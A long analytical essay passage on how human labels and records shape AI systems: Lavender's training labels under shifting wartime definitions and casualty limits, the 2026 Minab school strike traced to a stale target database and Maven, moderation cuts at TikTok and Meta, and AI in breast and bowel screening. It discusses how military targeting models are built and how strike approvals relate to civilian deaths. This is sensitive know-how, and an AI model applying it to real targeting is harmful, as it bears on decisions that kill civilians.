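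Even if the army's account is right, strike decisions are poor labels for membership. The more closely a commander weighs each strike, the more the decision depends on the house, the hour and the people inside. The price of bombs could also affect the decision. Three of Abraham's sources said the army used only cheap unguided bombs on junior operatives, and one explained that the army therefore would not strike those living in high-rise buildings. A model trained on completed strikes might learn that people who live in high-rises are rarely fighters.

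American practice in the war against Islamic State was different. Gersten, by then a senior commander in that war, said the limit was 30 civilians for Osama bin Laden but typically zero for a low-level commander. Abraham cites him as saying that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from Lloyd Austin, the general in charge of US Central Command. In the original Defense Daily interview, Gersten added that Austin had agreed "100 times out of 100", which makes the American limit look less rigid. Austin still had to approve such strikes, whereas A. said Israeli officers could accept 20 civilian deaths "even without special permission". A strike on the same low-level commander, at home with ten relatives, might therefore be recorded as refused in American files and approved in Israeli ones, so an ally that borrowed either army's labels would also import its policy.

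American limits also changed, from 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq to zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, and the Pentagon dropped the numbers from its doctrine in 2018. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth eased restrictions on airstrikes again early in his tenure, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘No stupid rules of engagement’ for US*. If engineers ever trained Maven on strike approvals, those from before and after his directive would reflect different rules.

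### One rescue worker with two labels

In this invented case, a man drives an ambulance for Gaza's civil defence service. On October 20, the orders define an operative as anyone on the payroll of a Hamas-run body, and an analyst marks him "operative". Six weeks later, new orders limit the term to members of the armed wing, and a second analyst reads the same file and marks him "not an operative". Under the law he is a civilian on both dates, but each analyst correctly applies the definition she was given, and both labels go into the training set.

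A classifier has to give identical features the same score, *p*. Standard training adds a penalty of −ln(*p*) for each positive label and −ln(1 − *p*) for each negative one. If *k* of the *n* labels for a set of features are positive, the total penalty is:

−*k* ln(*p*) − (*n* − *k*) ln(1 − *p*)

This is smallest when *p* = *k*/*n*, the share of positive labels. The driver has one positive label and one negative label, so his score is 50 out of 100. An officer would read that score as doubt about the driver, although neither analyst had any.

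If analysts had labelled 900 of his colleagues under the broad definition and 100 under the narrow one, everyone with the same profile would score 90. The score mostly reflects how many files the analysts labelled under each set of orders. The loosest rules therefore influence it most, because armies tend to approve the most strikes while those rules are in force. Israel Hayom reports that Israel fired about 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war, more than in the following eight months combined. If approvals followed the same pattern, more than half of the approvals in the whole period would date from the first seven weeks.

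Retraining on recent data is the usual response when a population changes, for example when fighters switch phones or more civilians start driving at night. The old labels correctly described people who have since become less typical. In the driver's case, the population stayed the same, but an order changed the definition of "operative". The old label still accurately records the old rule, but the army no longer uses that rule.

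Engineers might not be able to tell from the model's performance alone whether the label's meaning or people's behaviour had changed, since either change makes the model's recommendations look worse. They could ask analysts to relabel a random sample of old files under the current definition, using only the evidence available at the time. If the analysts reversed many of the old labels, the meaning had probably changed. If they upheld the old labels but the model did badly on recent cases, a change in behaviour would be the more likely cause. Some analysts should relabel the same files under the old definition, to show how often two people disagree when the definition is the same.

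### Dating, separating and retiring labels

Adding a date to each label takes almost no effort and lets engineers find the labels from a given week. But they can tell which rule applied only if someone also kept an exact history of the orders. Abraham's sources disagreed about whether the limit had been 15 or 20, so people are unlikely to be able to reconstruct that history from memory.

Software could instead attach a version number to each label, identifying the definition, threshold and casualty limit in force. The orders could stay classified, because engineers would need only the number. They could give the model the version number as an input and have it predict how analysts would label a person under the current version. This wouldn't work for a new rule until analysts had labelled cases under it.

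Recording the three answers separately deals with more of the problem. "Ambulance driver on the civil defence payroll, no evidence of a role in the armed wing" is true under both definitions. If a commander then refuses a strike because of the driver's neighbours, that refusal goes in a separate field and does not change the statement about the driver.

The Israeli process, as the army describes it, already has part of this structure, because analysts identify targets and commanders decide whether to strike. In the comments under Elliott's article, the former military lawyer Cox also stressed that selecting a target and estimating civilian harm are separate steps. If engineers took labels only from the analysts' step, a change in the casualty limit would not affect the training data, but a change in the definition of "operative" would, because analysts apply that definition.

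Elliott worries that another Israeli tool, Fire Factory, merges developing targets with choosing weapons for them. Cox replies that intelligence and operations staff need to work closely together. They could do that and still record their answers separately.

If analysts recorded only facts and software applied the rule of the day, nobody would need to reopen a file when the rule changed. But Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people do not judge rule violations by simply applying the rule to the facts. They wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. One group of participants said whether each item had certain features, for instance whether a dog was large. Another group read the rule that banned those features and said whether the item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 items,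 and 20 people in each group labelled every one.

In the meal and dog settings, applying the rule mechanically to the first group's answers produced 15 to 20 percentage points more violations than the second group found. For clothing and comments, the gap was under eight points. The counts should have matched if a violation meant only that a banned feature was present. A third group learned the setting but not the rule, and their answers also differed significantly from the second group's. Models trained on the mechanical labels wrongly flagged more items and lost accuracy by an amount comparable to the loss from discarding 50 to 95 percent of the training data.

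Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone. Their participants were online workers judging photographs and comments, so the size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to intelligence officers. It might even reverse when officers are under pressure to produce more targets. The experiment is still a good reason for a person to answer the legal question directly.

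The second group also reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the first. An analyst may therefore see the facts differently if she must also say whether the man may be attacked. Asking for the verdict before the facts rather than after them made no significant difference to the verdicts, so reordering the form may not help. It seems safer to have different people answer the two questions.

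When a rule ends, engineers can retire the labels made under it by removing them from training, but they don't have to remove them all. If a definition narrows, only the positive labels need checking, because anyone outside the broad definition is also outside the narrow one. If it widens, only the negatives need checking. A new casualty limit affects neither kind of label, provided the labels record only membership.

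Suppose analysts added 3,000 people to a list of operatives under a broad definition, 600 of them only because they had government jobs. If the analysts recorded their reasons, engineers can find and delete those 600. Otherwise the army must discard all 3,000 entries or review them again. At two hours a file, a review would take 6,000 hours, or a week and a half for the unit of 100 analysts in the earlier example. A busy army might not be able to spare the analysts, but the review would be feasible.

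### Would stricter rules undo the earlier training?

Tightening the rules does not by itself change a trained model. If officers raise the threshold, rescue workers may drop off the list, but they will return as soon as someone lowers it.

If strike decisions are used as labels, a lower casualty limit could even train the model on the wrong pattern. Under B.'s limit of five, the newly refused strikes would mostly be on men with large families at home. The model would learn to give such men lower scores, whether or not they were fighters, while a rescue worker who lived alone would keep his high score.

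Narrowing the definition of "operative" addresses the right question, but new labels may take a long time to outweigh the old ones. If 900 rescue workers already have positive labels, analysts would have to add more than 3,600 negative labels to bring the profile's score below 20. Once the orders exclude rescue workers, analysts have little reason to open their files, so they are unlikely to add that many. Deleting the 900 old labels and retraining the model would lower the score at once.

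Deletion matters even more if Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, because a list of known members doesn't record confirmed non-members. An analyst who decides under a narrow definition that a driver is not an operative leaves him off the list. The driver's colleagues whom analysts added under the broad definition stay on it until somebody removes them.

No public source shows that Lavender's engineers trained it on decisions made under the changing wartime orders, or that they removed any labels when the rules tightened, so any claim that something like this happened to Lavender is an inference. Its training data reportedly included civil defence workers, but that report concerns how engineers defined "operative" when they trained it. That definition could have caused errors even if the orders had never changed.

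B. said the machine "started bringing us" civil defence workers and police when the definition widened, which shows only that the output changed. If "operative" was an adjustable setting, as Elliott's account suggests, officers could have changed it back and restored the earlier results without affecting any label. If engineers widened the definition by adding names to the training list, the change would have kept affecting results after the order ended. Dated copies of the list would show which happened.

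## An outdated database entry and a lost correction: the Minab school strike

An entry in a target database can also go out of date because the place it describes changes, even when the rules stay the same. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026) reports that a preliminary American inquiry found the United States responsible. US military records still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

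### The entry and the note

The school building had once belonged to the base. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, dates its separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies American commands with target data, continued to label the building as military.

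In 2019 an American analyst studying possible targets in Iran discovered that the site was a school. Bloomberg reported this in June 2026, and the Russian state broadcaster RT summarised the report in *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026). The analyst recorded the finding in a tool that had no link to the authoritative database the Pentagon uses to prepare strikes. Bloomberg's sources said at least two databases of analysts' remarks on imagery also lacked this link.

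CNN's sources said that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes at the site but that the findings never reached the target database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). These findings could be the analyst's note or a second lost correction.

It is unclear how often anyone looked at the entry again. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after 2019. But a former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that an entry may not get another review until someone considers a strike. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026,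 on Opinio Juris) describes a Sky documentary in which a former DIA analyst said that the rules required a fresh check every three to five years, but that many records had gone years without one and the agency's leaders accepted this.

If Kaine is right, the reviewers can have done little more than confirm what the record already contained. Such a revalidation makes the entry look newer without adding evidence about the building.

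Even a small rate of change makes old entries unreliable. If a share *r* of listed buildings changes use each year, the share of entries still correct after *t* years is:

(1 − *r*)^*t*

If 2 percent of entries went out of date each year, a rate invented for illustration, about 94 percent would still be correct after three years, 90 percent after five and 82 percent after ten. A list of 1,000 buildings that nobody had checked for a decade would contain about 180 errors, even if the analysts had classified every building correctly at the time.

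### The strike

Before the war, Pentagon leaders pressed officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts therefore updated mobile targets such as missile launchers and aircraft first, because these posed the most immediate threat, according to 袁 (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a summary of CNN's reporting by China's Xinhua news agency. That order is reasonable for keeping track of locations, since buildings don't move, but a building's use can still change.

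Both of the military's target databases carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Two sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

In Maven, planners can generate target lists from the database and rank the targets by measures such as distance or the probability of destruction. Neither measure depends on whether the entry is current. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's September investigation found the Minab site among the targets Maven recommended for the first day. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) created the coordinates from the outdated DIA data.

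Counts of the dead range from 157 to 182. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157, including 123 children. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm, gives 157 as a minimum and also reports at least 95 wounded. Just Security reports at least 165 dead, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media reported 182 dead, of whom 168 were children and 14 were adults. That is 45 more children than the UN mission reported.

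The UN mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building and had not hit it by accident while attacking the base (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). This is compatible with an outdated database entry, because the missiles would then have hit the building the database listed. Aiming at the building does not imply that anyone who approved the strike knew it was a school. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Before the mission reported, Just Security argued that a mistake caused by stale data would not meet the intent standard in the International Criminal Court's treaty, but that failing to verify the target would still break the law of war.

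### An inquiry that nobody outside can read

The Pentagon's full inquiry reached CENTCOM in April. In May, CENTCOM's head said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. The public's information about the inquiry comes from unnamed people.

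Some of those people told Bloomberg in September that CENTCOM personnel had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They said that Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, and that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the missing assessment partly to staff cuts. Some personnel had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the investigation. The headline overstates AI's role, since the newsletter's own account also lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts as causes.

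Cohen's article for CNN does not mention Maven. It attributes the strike at least partly to outdated intelligence and the bypassed warnings.

CNN's sources say there were warnings, while Bloomberg's say staff were waiting for one that never came. These accounts seem to conflict, but they could both be true if the warnings were general. A notice that Iranian data needs updating applies to thousands of entries and doesn't identify which ones are wrong. An officer who saw no specific alert for Minab might have assumed the entry was accurate, but the lack of an alert is evidence of that only if the software would have raised one for a bad entry.

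Cohen also describes a gap in the military's checks after the strike. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which cover basic questions such as whether the strike hit and damaged its intended target. By that standard the Minab strike could count as a success. The third stage, which the DIA usually carries out, is a review of all the relevant imagery and other intelligence, but as of early July nobody had ordered it.

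A US official told CNN that the separate inquiry was meant to replace this stage, because the case needed investigators with no ties to agencies involved in the strike. The DIA had supplied the faulty entry, so this is a fair reason not to rely on its review alone. But CNN's sources said that both reviews could have gone ahead together. They also said that CENTCOM had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews with service members, although commanders still launching strikes could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes.

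### Old data or too much trust in software

In March, Albergotti (2026) reported for the news site Semafor, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the people who compiled the target lists were at fault. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because an internet search or a closer look at the imagery could have revealed it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings.

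Much of this account describes what normally happens before a strike, and it appeared before the inquiry was finished. The sources for Bloomberg's September report had taken part in the internal review, so they were probably better informed about Minab itself. The two explanations also address different steps, since old data explains why the entry was wrong and overreliance on Maven may explain why nobody noticed the error in time.

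The history supports Albergotti's sources on one point. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map (Just Security). At Minab, people had about ten years to correct the entry before the rush began, and the one analyst known to have noticed the error did not get the database changed. More time in February would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check recent images or other records.

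Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence. They argue that such systems amplify existing faults by turning old entries into strike decisions faster and in larger numbers, while leaving people less time to doubt them. They cite reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or almost one a minute. A polished interface can also hide where information came from. In their view, officers verify targets during the slow steps that software removes. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) found a similar view among former officials, who said the systems had largely worked as programmed but people might be unable to keep up.

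Faster targeting favours existing database entries unless the military also speeds up correction. A wrong entry can lead to a strike without anyone doing further work on it, whereas a correction needs somebody to notice the problem and get the record changed. Fast software can spread corrections too. If someone had entered the 2019 finding in the authoritative database, Maven would probably have stopped recommending the school as quickly as it had recommended it.

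The Minab strike was a failure of stored data and verification, and nothing published about it indicates that a model had drifted through retraining. A model that had never been retrained, or an ordinary database search, could have recommended the same building. The case resembles the training loop in that an outdated human judgment kept its influence while a later, better one had none.

The same entry could distort training or testing, though no source reports that it did. If engineers used the target database as their reference standard, they would mark a vision model wrong for correctly identifying the building as a school and right for repeating the old label. Adding a date to the label would help engineers find it, but someone would have to look at the building again to correct it, whereas engineers could correct a label made under old orders by looking up which rule had applied.

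### What the changes to Maven can catch

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and the software's maker, Palantir, made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its reviews of planned targets.

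Palantir told Bloomberg it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it. That may be a fair description of its contract, but some officers expected Maven to find such faults.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative database. A person has to change the entry, and until then anyone who consults the database outside Maven will find the old label. A warning that stayed only in Maven could be lost, much as the 2019 note was. There is good reason for the restriction, however, because software with permission to edit the database could introduce its own mistakes, and later checks might then treat those edits as confirmation.

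A check adds independent evidence if it uses observations that did not come from the database entry. Five reports that all copied the DIA's label count as one observation, even if a language model summarises them as five sources in agreement. The table applies this to Minab.

| Check | What it draws on | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the entry with reports that copied it | The old label | That the records agree |
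| Look up when someone last verified the entry | A date | That the entry was due for review |
| Search analysts' other tools | The 2019 note | That an analyst had identified a school |
| Compare old and recent satellite images | New observations | The fence, entrances and playground |
| Search websites and business listings | Public records | The school's name and location |

The existing warnings gave commanders a reason to look again but no new information about the building, roughly as in the second row.

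In a hypothetical list of 1,000 buildings, 50 entries are outdated. Software that rereads the same records flags 10 percent of the entries, whether or not they are correct. Of the 100 it flags, five are outdated, the same proportion as in the full list. A second program compares old and recent images, and flags 80 percent of the outdated entries and 10 percent of the valid ones. Of the 135 it flags, 40 are outdated. Of the 865 it passes, ten are outdated, or about 1.2 percent, compared with 5 percent in the full list.

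That improvement depends on someone examining the 135 flagged cases. At two hours each, the review would take 270 hours, and a commander in a hurry could bypass these warnings too.

The military already had software that could compare images in this way. According to Albergotti, human reviewers would normally request a comparison after noticing an anomaly, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Reviewers who see only a recent image and an old label may have no reason to ask. Running the comparison on every fixed target would remove the need for a reviewer to request it, though it is unclear from public accounts whether Maven now does this.

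Even new images don't guarantee a classification independent of the database. If engineers had trained the vision model on that database's classifications, it might have learned to treat former military buildings as military. An enemy could also put up a website for an invented school to protect a base, so analysts would have to check open sources against imagery or other evidence and record which source supported each conclusion.

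No public test shows how many outdated entries the revised Maven finds. Running it on the Minab records would be a weak test, since its developers already know what went wrong there. Analysts could draw a random sample of old entries, establish each building's current use without consulting Maven, and count how many of the outdated entries Maven had missed.

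## What content moderation and medical imaging show about shrinking human labels

Armies publish almost nothing about how many judgments their analysts make without software, or how often those judgments prove correct. Two civilian fields in which software has also taken over human judgments do publish figures. Social media companies are using AI to replace the moderators who decide whether posts break the rules. Meta and its employees disagree about whether decisions have improved. In breast-cancer screening, a large Swedish trial used software to do most of the work of the second radiologist who would normally check each scan. The trial found more cancers with far fewer human readings.

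### Moderator cuts at TikTok and Meta

TikTok said in a report covered by Euronews (2024) that it moderates content automatically by default, but that its moderators' feedback helps improve the software. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to publish such reports, including staff numbers.

TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, 41 percent fewer than the 6,354 it had in October 2024, according to the e-commerce writer Drecksler (2026). TikTok made the cut before 2026 and has since added 64 moderators. Its EU audience grew over much of the same period, from 169 million users in the first half of 2025, as reported in TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025), to 189 million a year later.

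TikTok announced several of these cuts publicly. A database kept by Eurofound, an EU agency, lists a cut of 150 trust and safety jobs in Berlin in July 2025. A month later, TikTok said it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes hundreds more layoffs at TikTok and Meta in Ireland and Spain, and says the companies moved part of the work elsewhere. Moderators in other countries still make human decisions, so job cuts don't necessarily mean an equal loss of human labels.

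Software now makes nearly all of TikTok's removals. The company took down about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 percent of them without human review. The share was 93.8 percent in the previous half-year, according to Social Media Today. Elton gives a higher worldwide figure of more than 97 percent of 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026. That figure counts removals made with automated detection, which may include some that a person also reviewed.

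The remaining 5.9 percent in the EU still comes to about six million removals in six months. A fraction of that number would end the shortage for an army with a few thousand labels. But the human supply has shrunk unevenly. In the year to October 2024, TikTok cut its German-language moderators from 837 to 597, while the number of moderators who review profiles or photos and need no particular language rose from 413 to 1,508. Unit 8200's reported cuts to Arabic specialists likewise removed people who could judge what a message meant.

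Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human reviewers protect the public from material the algorithm misses. Their decisions on these posts are especially useful for training because they correct the software's false negatives.

Meta is making a similar change. It says AI already does half of its content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). That headline is misleading because the 90 percent refers to workload, which can fall without staff falling by the same amount. Under the plan, first reported by the Financial Times, AI would take over more than 90 percent of the review workload for certain formats by the end of 2026 (The News International, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, 2026).

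In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" were doing the remaining work. Two summaries of that report differ on how small the teams are. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) describes cuts of half or two-thirds in some groups. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, writes that some teams have half or two-thirds of their staff left. At the two-thirds figure, a team of 30 would have 10 people left by the first account and 20 by the second.

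The employees said the AI systems handle nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should have stayed up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human moderators misjudge 10 percent of posts in every language. Suppose also that the software misjudges 7.5 percent of posts in the major languages, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 19.5 percent in all other languages. The software's average error rate would be 8.7 percent, 13 percent lower than the human rate, even though mistakes in the smaller languages would have almost doubled.

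Outsiders can't check this with the data that platforms file under the DSA. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of that data, notes that the law doesn't require platforms to report the language of the content they moderate. It also found that automated moderation tends to be faster and more uniform than human moderation, which is more often specific to one territory.

A group called Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns by Meta in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. The increase may reflect more takedowns or more people reporting them to the group.

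Meta's comparison also depends on who decided which answers were mistakes. For most posts, an answer can only be checked against another human judgment. If the company keeps cutting reviewers, it will have fewer people who can tell whether the next version of the software is still better than they are.

### How appeals produce labels

Appeals replace some of the human decisions that automation removes. When software takes down a post, the user can contest the decision, and under the DSA a platform may not settle such complaints by automated means alone. If a human reviewer restores the post, engineers can add it to the next training set with its label corrected from "violation" to "acceptable."

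A reviewer who handles an appeal knows what the software decided, so the review is not strictly independent. But the user may supply evidence that the software never had, for instance by showing that a slur was a quotation. A reversal is therefore about as useful a label as an analyst's reasoned rejection of a recommendation, while upholding a removal is closer to an analyst's approval of one.

Platforms reversed almost 50 million decisions on users' content or accounts in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). This total doesn't give an error rate, because it doesn't include mistakes that nobody contested.

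The same problem could affect TikTok's accuracy figure. For the second half of 2025, the company reported that 97.6 percent of its automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct". If people checked a random sample, that figure is an estimate of precision. If "confirmed" only means that no appeal succeeded, it could be much too high. Suppose 100 of 1,000 removals are wrong, but only 24 are reversed on appeal. The platform would report 97.6 percent accuracy, although only 90 percent of the removals were correct.

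Even if the 97.6 percent accuracy rate is right, about 2.3 million of the roughly 98 million automated removals in the first half of 2026 would have been wrong. That is more than 600 for each of TikTok's EU moderators.

Users can also expose posts that the software wrongly leaves up, by reporting them and contesting a refusal to act. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the DSA, overturned 70 percent of the refusals to remove reported hate speech that it reviewed between April 2025 and March 2026. *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* gives rates of 83 percent for TikTok, 74 for Instagram, 61 for Facebook and 58 for YouTube. People tend to pursue disputes they expect to win, so these aren't error rates for all refusals. They are still evidence of false negatives, which TikTok's 97.6 percent doesn't measure.

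Appeals work only if somebody handles them properly. KPMG compared the independent audits that the DSA requires and found that content moderation duties received the most negative opinions, especially the handling of users' complaints. One Meta employee told the Guardian that it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a nuanced case. Cutting the people who hear appeals removes a second source of human labels while the first is shrinking.

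### Human labels written by language models

Human labels can also disappear without anyone losing a job. Companies and researchers buy many labels from online workers paid per task, who can finish sooner by pasting the task into a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model, based on keystroke records and software that detects machine-written text. A buyer without those tools would have counted every summary as human.

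In a follow-up experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30 percent of workers used a model when they had no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. The summaries written with a model were high-quality but similar to one another. As with the annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions, agreement among workers who used a model would be weak evidence that they were right.

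These estimates are old for this field and concern writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort. A contractor who outlines trucks on a secure military network has less opportunity to use an outside model and less to gain from it. The risk is greater for analysts who read long files. If an analyst never sees the targeting system's score for the mechanic but asks an approved language model to summarise his messages, the summary might leave out the calls about family cars. Her decision would then repeat the software's omission, but the database would list the decision as independent.

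### One radiologist instead of two

European breast-screening programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. If they disagree or a case is difficult, a consensus meeting decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. Double reading finds cancers that one person would miss, but it takes a lot of time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

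Breast-screening programmes differ in how independent the second opinion is. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes German screening, where two radiologists interpret each scan independently. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that in the Swedish region that ran the MASAI trial, the second radiologist could see the first one's decision. The human labels there were therefore already partly dependent on each other before AI was introduced.

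The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening supported by an AI system called Transpara. The system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those that scored 10 went to two. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they were supposed to read each scan before turning on marks that showed where the software had found something suspicious.

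*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. Those totals include consensus meetings and the first reading that every woman still received, so the 44 percent figure understates the drop in second readings. Nearly 53,000 scans in the control group had a second reader. In the AI group, only the 3,800 scans that scored 10 and the 368 that got no score and went through standard reading had one, a drop of about 92 percent.

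The remaining readings were not independent of the software either. Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more cautious about calling back low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones. Similarly, taking a recommendation into account can improve an analyst's decision but make it a worse label for training.

The trial's results were nevertheless good.

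| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The last two rows come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, or within two years of the last one, and they show what screening missed. The rates correspond to about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the control group. Sensitivity, the same measure as recall in targeting, is therefore 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group.

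The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer with AI to 18 percent more. Before the trial, the researchers decided to accept up to 20 percent more, so the result met their standard for being no worse than double reading.

The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group, although the groups were random and should have contained about the same number. If all the extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers would have fallen by far more than 11. Doctors would probably have found many of them at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes. Among growths that had not yet invaded nearby tissue,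 the number of lowest-grade cases did not increase, which is a good sign because finding more of them would mostly add unnecessary treatment. Among invasive cancers, however, the lowest grade increased most, with 100 cases in the AI group and 67 in the control group.

Other screening programmes also report good results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that with AI, detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent, and radiologists' workload fell by a third. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, warns against averaging the three main prospective trials because they addressed different questions. One replaced a radiologist with AI, and another added AI to a programme that had always used one reader.

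Screening could drop most of its second readings without losing accuracy partly because Transpara's most important labels did not come from those readings. Its developers used biopsy results to mark more than 10,000 cancers. They also went back to earlier mammograms and marked cancers that had been visible but that radiologists had missed. The model could therefore learn from cases that the human readers had got wrong, which it couldn't have done by imitating them.

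Biopsies are still selective labels, since doctors perform them mainly on women who have been called back, and the software now influences who is called back. Interval cancers supply some of the missing labels. A woman whom both the radiologist and the software wrongly cleared may find a lump a year later, and the regional cancer registry will record her diagnosis.

Radiologists also continued to overrule the software. They called back only 38.9 percent of the women whose scans Transpara placed in its highest risk group, although their instructions were to call back everyone in that group except obvious false alarms. In a news release from The Lancet, quoted by AJMC, Gommers said the trial doesn't support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still reads every scan.

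Another design keeps more human decisions independent of the AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. The AI acted as a third reader and could send a scan to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design found more cancers than ordinary double reading, but it doesn't offer the time savings that make AI attractive to a short-staffed clinic.

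### Whether doctors get worse without the AI

An army that wanted more independent decisions could ask its analysts to work without the system for a while, but that would help less if using the system had already weakened their skills. The most direct evidence on this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

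*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and it was on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

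Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of examinations before the introduction (226 of 795) and in 22.4 percent afterwards (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the decline is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

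Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the marks may become less motivated and attentive when no marks appear. An earlier experiment found that doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them. But the Polish study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may therefore have been busier and seen different kinds of patients.

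In the same study, doctors using AI after its introduction found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before they had AI, which adds to this doubt. A randomised trial of the same software had shown a relative improvement of about 20 percent. The decline in skill may have been large enough to cancel that benefit, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also declined most, which could partly be a return to normal after a few unusually good months.

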